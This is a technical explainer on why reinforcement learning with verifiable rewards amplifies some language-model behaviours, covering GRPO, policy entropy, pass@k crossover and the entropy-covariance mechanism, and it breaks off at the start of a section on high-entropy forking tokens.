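# Why reinforcement learning amplifies some behaviours of language models: falling entropy, forking tokens and rank bias

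## What amplification is and how it is measured

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one of them. The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a later stage, common in mathematics and programming, in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so.

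RLVR usually raises the share of correct answers. Some ways of answering that the base model used only occasionally also come to fill nearly all of its output, while others almost disappear. Amplification here means a rise, through reinforcement learning (RL), in the probability of behaviour that the starting model already produced. Sharpening is amplification that concentrates probability on what was already likely. If a format goes from a quarter of a model's answers to all of them, it has been amplified, but this is not sharpening if another format was more common at the start.

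Nearly all the evidence on why this happens comes from open models of up to about 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematics. These experiments cannot show whether the findings hold for the much larger models that companies now sell.

### One round of training

A round of training starts with a problem, or prompt, $x$. The model writes several responses, each a complete attempt with working and a final answer. A checker compares each final answer with the known one (for code, it runs the unit tests) and returns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The checker does not grade the working. The training algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better a response scored than the average for its prompt, and uses the advantages to adjust the model's parameters $\theta$.

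The RL literature calls the model a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, when it treats the model as a probability distribution over next tokens and so over whole responses. One complete sampled response $y$ is a trajectory, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The basic update follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[A(y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

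The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make token $y_t$ more probable. The advantage $A(y)$ sets the sign and size of the step. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so a token in a key reasoning step gets the same credit as a comma. The expectation covers only responses that the model samples. A correct solution that is never sampled can gain probability only indirectly, through its resemblance to sampled responses.

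Most of the experiments in this literature use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a learned reward model still did the scoring. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and computes each advantage from the group's own rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar R$ is the average reward in the group and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of those rewards.

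In a group of 8 responses with 2 correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct response gets $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. If only one response were correct, it would get +2.65 and the seven wrong ones would get −0.38 each. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the problem contributes no push in either direction.

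Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a proposal to remove it, with the warning that removal gives less weight to problems on which only a few answers are correct. Standard GRPO therefore gives rare successes a large weight when they are sampled, but many groups contain none. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, a group of eight answers will include both right and wrong ones about 94% of the time. At a success rate of 2%, this falls to about 15%.

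The full GRPO objective adds two brakes to the policy gradient:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big\}\right]$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as the trainer takes further steps on the same batch of samples. Clipping is the brake on that drift. For a response with a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once $\rho$ passes $1+\varepsilon$, so a further rise in that token's probability brings no benefit. For a negative advantage the same happens below $1-\varepsilon$. (The limit is on profit, so to speak: other tokens' gradients can still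 carry a probability past it.)

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, raising a token's probability from 0.01 improves the objective only up to 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 never reaches the upper limit because probabilities cannot exceed 1. DAPO, the GRPO variant used as the baseline in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), loosens the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged, which is known as "clip-higher".

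The other limit on how far the policy moves is the KL penalty, which penalises divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before RL. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over tokens that the current policy would produce, of the log of the current policy's probability divided by the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, while DAPO drops the penalty.

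### Entropy per token and per response

One of the competing explanations of amplification is about lost randomness, so it matters how researchers measure randomness. Token entropy is the uncertainty of the next-token distribution at one position. In the definition that Wang and colleagues use,

$$H_t=-\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats; a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. Policy entropy is token entropy averaged over positions and prompts, and it is the curve that people usually plot during training.

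Policy entropy is easy to confuse with the entropy of whole responses, that is, with how uncertain it is which complete text will come out. By the chain rule of entropy, the latter equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a response:

$$H(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t H_t\Big]$$

Policy entropy is an average per token, while the entropy of a whole response is a total, so one can fall while the other rises if responses get longer. Suppose that during training a model goes from writing 200 tokens at 0.5 nats per token to writing 1,000 tokens at 0.2 nats per token. Its policy entropy falls by 60%, but the entropy of a whole response doubles from 100 to 200 nats.

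Neither quantity counts distinct ways of solving a problem. A model that chooses with equal probability between an algebraic and a geometric proof at its first token, then writes the next 500 tokens deterministically, has two methods but a policy entropy of only about 0.0014 nats. A model with one method and a hundred ways to phrase it would have far higher entropy by either measure. A fall in policy entropy therefore suggests, but does not establish, a loss of variety in solutions.

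### Pass@k and why curves cross

A more direct measure of what a model can still do is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. At large $k$, the measure approaches the share of problems that the model can solve at all. In practice researchers draw $n\ge k$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

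$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong.

RL can raise a benchmark's average pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, which a base model solves with probabilities 0.30 and 0.02. After RL, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.

| $k$ | Base model | Trained model |
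|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | nearly 1 | 0.50 |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt. The base model is ahead from seven attempts onwards, because the trained model spends its extra attempts on a problem it has already solved or on one it can no longer solve. Which model is better depends on how many attempts a user can make and whether a checker can pick out a correct one. The trained model suits someone who wants one answer to a homework question, but someone searching for a formal proof with a program that verifies each candidate may well prefer the base model.

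*DeepSeekMath* reported an early sign of this pattern. RL improved the accuracy of a majority vote among $K$ responses on two mathematics benchmarks but left pass@K unchanged. *DeepSeekMath* interpreted this as evidence that RL had promoted correct responses the model could already produce and had not improved its fundamental capabilities.

### Models that settle on one format

It is hard to tell what RL amplified in most public models, because only the developer knows what the pretraining data contained. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mixtures of open datasets. The mixtures contained general mathematical text and up to three collections of worked problems, each with a recognisable style. TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with solutions in code. OpenMathInstruct1 has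 1.8 million, also with code but in a different format, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million with solutions in ordinary prose. The researchers then ran RL on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and tracked which style each response followed.

The models converged on a single style. Within the first pass over the training problems, a 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three collections began writing almost only TinyGSM-style code, and its accuracy rose most sharply at the same time. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples rose by about 5%, but pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. With the KL coefficient raised from 0.001 to 0.01, the model still wrote some solutions in prose, pass@64 held steady, and pass@1 ended up about the same.

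The style that RL amplifies is not always the most common or the most accurate one at the start. In one mixture, the base model answered in OpenMathInstruct1 style 62% of the time and in TinyGSM style 28% of the time, but after RL it answered in TinyGSM style. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting proportions hardly changed, but the model ended up using OpenMathInstruct1 style, even though TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. Accuracy fell near the end of this run and finished lower than in the first.

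Model size also affected the outcome. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the three-collection mixture moved to prose, which had been its rarest style and was less accurate than TinyGSM at initialization. In most runs, reinforcement learning amplified the style that was most accurate after pretraining, but these exceptions seem to me to rule out explaining the outcome by starting frequency or starting accuracy alone.

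RL did more than make these small models converge on a format, although that accounts for the most visible part of the change. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone, with no rival style to suppress, also improved under RL, and its code grew more uniform, down to the choice of quotation marks. After RL on grade-school problems, the 1-billion-parameter models also did better on MATH-500, a harder benchmark, where the model pretrained on all three collections went from 33.4% to 43.8%. On the still harder AIME competition problems, pass@1 barely moved while pass@64 improved, the reverse of what happened on GSM8K.

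### Base models that overtake trained ones

The wider dispute began with a finding about capability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions at up to 1,024 samples per problem. The models were mainly from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B served as a check on another family. For code and visual reasoning, most of the starting models had already had some instruction tuning. The trained models did better at small $k$, but their starting models overtook them at larger $k$. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$.

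The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it along the way (figures in per cent):

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
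| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On held-out problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. This is one run on one model, but it suggests that the loss of coverage comes mostly from continued training rather than immediately with any improvement. The same paper's comparison of six algorithms is consistent with this. Reinforce++, a relative of GRPO, finished slightly above the base model at pass@256 on all three problem sets. GRPO's row in that comparison matches its 150-step figures, so the algorithms may have been compared before most of the loss occurred.

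To see whether the trained models had learned to solve anything new, Yue and colleagues listed the problems that each model solved at least once. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a subset of a coding benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. They also found that the trained model's responses were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own likelier responses, but this test used only two problems, so it is weak evidence. By contrast, a distilled model, which learns from a stronger model's written solutions, stayed above its base model across the whole pass@k curve.

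Raising the trained model's sampling temperature flattens its token distributions. When its entropy matched the base model's, it recovered a little of the lost pass@k but remained below the base model. Lower entropy therefore seems to explain only part of the loss. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which seems at odds with the protective effect in *Echo Chamber*. The results need not contradict each other, because the models and coefficients differ, but a KL penalty does not necessarily preserve variety.

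Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, dispute the conclusion that RLVR adds nothing new, because pass@k credits lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would hit the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if its answer and its chain of thought, the written working, are both correct. On this measure, with another language model as judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO scored higher than its base model at every $K$ up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, and the comparison uses only one trained model and an imperfect judge.

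Wen and colleagues also describe ProRL, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), who found new reasoning patterns after RLVR but acknowledged a loss in pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had kept to one domain and stopped too soon. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports a similar criticism of runs that end after a few hundred steps. The disagreement has continued into 2026, and the title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues.

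Guesswork probably explains some of the crossing on AIME. But Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one valid chain for 24 out of 25 problems. They also saw the curves cross in programming, where passing every unit test by luck is close to impossible. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports the same crossing in formal theorem proving, where the checker verifies each step. Better reasoning is also compatible with amplification. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO raises the probability of correct chains on average, provided that correct chains lead to correct answers more often than flawed ones do. Their proof concerns chains that the model already samples with some probability, and does not show that RL creates new ones.

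### Three explanations

According to the entropy view, training raises reward by using up policy entropy, so improvement slows as the model's outputs become less random. According to the forking-token view, almost all the gains come from a minority of high-entropy tokens, where a response can go in different directions. According to the rank-bias view, updates raise the probability of correct responses that were already likely and neglect rare correct ones.

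The name "rank bias" can mislead because the ranking is in He and colleagues' analysis, not in GRPO's objective. They sorted each group's responses by probability under the starting model, then checked which of the correct ones had become more probable after training. GRPO compares rewards within a group and gives two correct responses in the same group the same advantage, however improbable one of them was. He and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not inherently favour likely solutions.

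## The view that reward is bought with entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of the entropy view in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They argue that training raises reward by using up policy entropy, along a predictable curve, and that reward reaches its ceiling when the entropy runs out. On this account, training amplifies responses that already have high probability because they tend to be correct more often than improbable ones. As these responses become more probable still, accuracy rises, but the next round of training has less variety to select from.

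Cui and colleagues make an empirical claim about how accuracy and entropy move together, and they also make a mathematical claim about what causes entropy to fall. Either claim could be true even if the other were false.

### Eleven models without a brake on entropy

The team ran RL on mathematics and programming tasks with 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters: five from the Qwen2.5 family, three from Mistral, two from Llama, and DeepSeek-Math-7B. They mainly used GRPO with eight responses per prompt, and discarded prompts for which the responses were all right or all wrong. They trained weaker models on easier problems because RL was otherwise unstable.

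The objective had no KL penalty and no entropy bonus (an extra reward for randomness), so no term in it rewarded the model for staying uncertain. But it kept the usual clipping at 0.2, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping can itself raise or lower entropy.

Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on validation problems rose quickly and levelled off. Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training produced less than a tenth of the accuracy gain.

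### The exponential curve and its ceiling

When Cui and colleagues plotted validation accuracy $R$ against policy entropy $\mathcal H$, the points from each run lay close to a curve with two fitted coefficients:

$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal H}+b$$

With positive $a$, accuracy rises as entropy falls. The slope is $-a\,e^{\mathcal H}$, so each further nat of entropy lost adds less accuracy than the one before. At zero entropy the curve ends at $R=b-a$, which Cui and colleagues treat as the highest score the model can reach with that training data.

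With invented coefficients of $a=0.2$ and $b=0.6$, accuracy is about 24% at an entropy of 0.6 nats per token, 33% at 0.3 nats and 40% at zero. Training for longer cannot raise accuracy above 40%, because entropy cannot fall below zero.

The team also fitted $a$ and $b$ to the first 36 training steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models, then used the curve to predict accuracy over the next 200. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of the error, averaged 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. For the final step alone, it was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in code.

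These errors are small, but the test may have been easy. Thirty-six steps were 15% of those runs, and about three quarters of the change happened in the first 8% of the average run. If the Qwen2.5 runs followed the same pattern, the fitted points already covered most of the curve, and guessing that accuracy would rise slightly and then level off might have been almost as accurate. The exponential is also hard to distinguish from a straight line at low entropies. With the invented coefficients above, a straight line stays within 1.3 points of the curve between 0 and 0.6 nats.

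The coefficients appear to depend on the model and its training data. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLOO, which compares each response with the others in its group, and PRIME, which adds a learned reward for intermediate steps, the points fell on the same curve as with GRPO. Changing the training data changed the coefficients. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both $a$ and $b$ varied smoothly with the logarithm of model size, and Cui and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this to forecast a larger model's final score from smaller ones.

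None of this shows that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, and any two quantities that do this will form a smooth curve when plotted against each other, even if neither affects the other. A causal test would have to change one and measure the other. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) did this by rewarding low entropy without using labelled answers.

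Tan and Hong (2025) attempt to explain the trade-off from theory in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*. But they analyse training with a KL penalty, which these runs lacked, and they assume that the policy moves along a one-parameter path.

### Entropy change as a covariance

The mathematical claim is on firmer ground. At one position in a response, the model computes a raw score, or logit, $z_a$ for each token $a$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

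$$\pi_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Suppose that an update adds a small amount $\delta_a$ to each logit. To first order, the probabilities change by

$$\Delta\pi_a\approx\pi_a\big(\delta_a-\bar\delta\big),\qquad \bar\delta=\sum_b\pi_b\,\delta_b$$

A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. (Adding the same constant to every logit does nothing.) To first order, the token entropy $H=-\sum_a\pi_a\log\pi_a$ changes by

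$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a(1+\log\pi_a)\,\Delta\pi_a=-\sum_a\log\pi_a\,\Delta\pi_a$$

The 1 drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero. Substituting the expression for $\Delta\pi_a$ gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a\pi_a\log\pi_a\big(\delta_a-\bar\delta\big)=-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_a,\ \delta_a\big)$$

Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of likely tokens relative to those of unlikely ones, and rises when it does the reverse. Cui and colleagues adapted the proof from Jiacai Liu.

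Consider three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their log-probabilities are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303, and the entropy is 0.802 nats. If an update raises the first logit by 0.1 and leaves the others alone, the average of $\log\pi_a\,\delta_a$ is $0.7\times(-0.357)\times0.1=-0.025$. The product of the two separate averages is $-0.802\times0.07=-0.056$. The covariance is the difference, +0.031, so entropy falls by about 0.031 nats. The same calculation for the other tokens gives:

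| Token whose logit rises by 0.1 | Probability | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | −0.031 |
| Second | 0.2 | +0.016 |
| Third | 0.1 | +0.015 |

For a change $\varepsilon$ in a single logit, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write the result in closed form as

$$\Delta H\approx-\varepsilon\,\pi_k\,(H+\log\pi_k)$$

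The sign flips at $\pi_k=e^{-H}$, which is about 0.45 in the example. Raising the logit of a token whose probability is above that threshold sharpens the distribution, and raising the logit of a token below it spreads the distribution out. Lowering a logit has the opposite effect, so lowering the third logit by 0.1 reduces entropy by 0.015 nats. Training can therefore make a model more certain by penalising unlikely tokens as well as by rewarding likely ones.

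To connect this to reward, one needs to know how an RL update moves the logits. Cui and colleagues assume a tabular policy, in which every token in every context has a logit of its own that training can adjust independently. Under the plain policy gradient, the change in a logit is then

$$\delta_a=\eta\,\pi_a\Big(A_a-\sum_b\pi_bA_b\Big)=\eta\,\pi_aA_a$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_a$ is the advantage of token $a$. The sum vanishes because advantages average zero under the policy. Natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how far it shifts the output distribution, removes the factor $\pi_a$ and gives $\delta_a=\eta A_a$. The corresponding changes in entropy are

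$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log\pi_a,\ \pi_aA_a)\qquad\text{(policy gradient)}$$

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log\pi_a,\ A_a)\qquad\text{(natural policy gradient)}$$

If only the first token in the three-token example leads to a correct answer, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. Entropy then falls by $0.10\eta$ under the policy gradient and by $0.31\eta$ under the natural gradient. If only the third token leads to a correct answer, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, and entropy rises by $0.03\eta$ and $0.15\eta$ respectively.

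Whether RL lowers entropy depends on whether the model's most probable continuations are also the good ones, so the fall is not mathematically necessary. Cui and colleagues think they usually are at the start of training, because pretraining leaves the model's confidence fairly well matched to its accuracy.

### Does the formula describe real training?

The team checked the policy-gradient version by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using fresh samples for each update and no clipping. They recorded the covariance and the change in entropy at each step, and the two curves had similar shapes. Covariance was high early on, when entropy was falling fast, and then settled at a lower level. It stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. It was also larger on easy prompts than on hard ones, as one would expect if a model's likely answers are more reliable on problems it finds easy.

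The theorem concerns the choice of one token at one position, but for this check Cui and colleagues treated a whole response as one action and divided its log-probability by its length. The derivation also assumes independent logits, while a neural network computes all its logits from shared parameters, so an update to one token's logit in one context changes many others. The abstract describes the match as exact, but the comparison consists of two curves that look alike, with no measure of fit.

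In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) ran a stricter test at the level of tokens. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six RL objectives, then compared neighbouring checkpoints. The covariance formula, given the actual change in every logit, correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell in 42 of 44 cases. Its median error for the size of the change was 12.7%.

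This is good evidence for the formula in terms of logit changes, though that is not so surprising, since a first-order expansion has to hold when changes are small. It does not test the step from advantages to logit changes. That step looks less well supported, because *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between entropy change and the covariance with advantage in other GRPO runs.

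### Entropy bonuses, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

If a lack of entropy limits performance, the obvious remedy is to reward the model for keeping entropy high. Cui and colleagues first tried an entropy bonus, which is standard elsewhere in RL. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over the other baselines. A KL penalty towards the reference model also stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL training, likewise reports that a uniform bonus had no stable setting.

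The team then looked for the tokens that contribute most to the fall. For each token $y_i$ in a batch of $N$ sampled tokens, they computed

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_i)=\Big(\log\pi(y_i)-\frac1N\sum_j\log\pi(y_j)\Big)\Big(A(y_i)-\frac1N\sum_jA(y_j)\Big)$$

Averaged over the batch, this is the covariance between log-probability and advantage. It roughly approximates the natural-gradient formula, because it compares tokens from all positions in the batch, while the formula compares the alternatives at a single position.

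At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the values were very uneven:

| Tokens, ranked by covariance | Average value |
|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
| All | 0.003 |

If the top half averages 0.152 and all tokens average 0.003, the bottom half must average about −0.146. Most of the tokens' effects on entropy therefore cancel out, leaving a small surplus. The top 0.2% of tokens contribute $0.002\times3.112\approx0.006$ to the overall average, about twice that surplus. Restraining a few tokens in a thousand could therefore plausibly halt or even reverse the fall in entropy.

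Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are two ways to apply that restraint. Clip-Cov finds the tokens whose covariance lies between 1 and 5, picks some of them at random, and removes them from the gradient. This removes 0.02% of all tokens in the batch, or about 400 of the two million tokens in a batch of 2,048 responses with 1,000 tokens each.

KL-Cov keeps every token in the gradient but adds a penalty to those with the highest covariance (the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion one). The penalty is a KL divergence from the policy that generated the batch, not from the model before RL, so it slows change at those tokens without tying them to their original probabilities.

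Both methods let the team control entropy. Clipping more tokens or raising the KL coefficient increased it, and KL-Cov gave the steadier entropy curves.

### Which tokens reach the extremes

The size of the covariances suggests that Clip-Cov and KL-Cov do not work by curbing over-aggressive reinforcement of tokens the model is already confident in. That is a natural reading, though, and *What Broke & Why* explains Clip-Cov this way.

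A token's value is positive when the token is more likely than average and its response has a positive advantage, or when the token is less likely than average and its response has a negative advantage. For a likely token, the value has an upper limit. The first bracket in the formula can be at most about the policy entropy $\mathcal H$, because the average log-probability of sampled tokens is roughly $-\mathcal H$ and no log-probability can exceed zero. In a group of eight, the second bracket can be at most 2.65, which is the advantage of a response that is the only correct one in its group.

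At an average entropy of 0.3 nats, a rewarded token can therefore reach at most $0.3\times2.65\approx0.8$. For a rewarded token to reach 5.65, the average entropy would have to be above 2.1 nats, which is about as random as an even choice among eight tokens at every position. A model that writes coherent mathematics is unlikely to have an average entropy that high.

An unlikely token in a penalised response has no such limit, because a log-probability can be as far below zero as one likes. The table shows how improbable a token must be to reach 5.65, again at an average entropy of 0.3 nats:

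| Wrong responses in the group of eight | Advantage of a wrong response | Probability at which the value reaches 5.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0.003 |
| 6 | −0.58 | 0.00004 |

The most extreme tokens must then be mostly rare tokens in responses that training penalises. When average entropy is 0.3 nats, the same holds for every token in Clip-Cov's window, because a rewarded token cannot reach a covariance of 1 unless average entropy exceeds about 0.38 nats. This is an inference from the formula and the size of GRPO's advantages. Cui and colleagues do not report which tokens their methods selected, and their explanation stresses likely tokens with high advantages.

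Later work is consistent with this. Yu and colleagues note that unlikely tokens with negative updates can also produce large positive covariances. In their trained models that did not break down, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 93% of the positive covariance within failed responses, but only 5% to 13% within successful ones. They set the cut-off separately for each group, so these figures show how concentrated the covariance is within each group, not which group has more of it. The figures exclude GTPO, one of the six objectives, because ties at the cut-off brought in more than half of the tokens in its failed responses. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that low-probability tokens with negative advantage reduce entropy, and that restricting them raises it.

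If the inference is right, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov work largely by reducing the penalty on unusual choices in wrong answers. When a wrong answer contains a good but unusual step, GRPO penalises that step along with the mistake. The success of the two methods would then be weaker evidence than it seems that entropy collapses because training keeps rewarding confident answers. It would not refute that idea, because rewarded likely tokens are far more numerous than penalised unusual ones, and their small contributions could still add up.

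### Results against GRPO and clip-higher

Cui and colleagues compared the two methods with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO plus clip-higher at an upper limit of 0.28, on Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used seven mathematics benchmarks, and the table shows four of them, with figures in per cent. The published averages differ by up to 1.3 points from the plain mean of the seven scores, so both appear here.

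| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Published average | Plain mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 58.7 | 78.8 | 38.6 | 39.1 |
| 7B, clip-higher | 18.1 | 11.5 | 56.6 | 79.2 | 38.8 | 39.8 |
| 7B, Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 58.2 | 80.4 | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| 7B, KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 61.4 | 80.8 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| 32B, GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 69.7 | 84.2 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
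| 32B, clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| 32B, Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 67.2 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| 32B, KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 74.5 | 84.6 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

KL-Cov beats GRPO by about 2 points at 7 billion parameters and by about 6 at 32 billion. Cui and colleagues suspect that the larger model gained more because pretraining had given it more to explore. On AIME 2024, however, clip-higher alone raises the larger model's score from 21.8% to 35.6%, almost as much as KL-Cov does. Its scores are lower on other benchmarks, notably MATH-500, and they report that it became unstable as training went on. The table doesn't show how much results varied over repeated runs, which matters most for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the differences are small.

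Yu and colleagues tried both methods, with a single run per setting, and got mixed results. On their 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov had the best average over five benchmarks (27.8%, against 24.4% for GRPO), and KL-Cov did worse than GRPO. On the 7-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov came first with 35.7%, against 31.7% for GRPO, but Clip-Cov's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses ran into the length limit without giving a final answer. Restraining high-covariance tokens can help, but neither method does so reliably.

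The gains also fit poorly with the idea that a model must give up entropy to gain reward. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, the KL-Cov runs had more than ten times as much entropy and were more accurate. On the fitted curve, with $a$ and $b$ fixed, higher entropy means lower accuracy, so KL-Cov must have put the model on a different curve. The coefficients therefore cannot depend only on the model and its data, even if they hardly change between GRPO, RLOO and PRIME. The curve seems to describe what happens when nobody intervenes, rather than a trade-off that every method has to make.

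### How far the authors take the claim

Cui and colleagues do not call the exponential relation universal, and they mention other teams that saw different entropy patterns with different starting models or with off-policy data, meaning responses that the current policy did not generate. They also found no relation between the level at which their methods held entropy and the model's performance, and they leave open whether an ideal level exists.

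They also take their results as conditional support for Yue and colleagues' claim that RL only draws out what the base model could already do. If entropy runs out, there is a predictable ceiling. But they attribute that ceiling to the entropy mechanism of language models, not to RL itself. Pretraining provides a strong starting policy but also narrows the range of outputs, which may leave RL with too little to explore.

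## The view that a minority of uncertain tokens carries the gains

Policy entropy is an average over token positions, and entropy varies widely between them. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang and colleagues) examines the positions separately and attributes nearly all the gains from RLVR to the high-entropy minority. It argues that training on the other tokens adds little or even hinders learning. If this is right, RL amplifies a way of reasoning mainly by changing the odds at a few choices, and leaves the words that carry out each choice mostly unchanged.

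### Certain and uncertain positions

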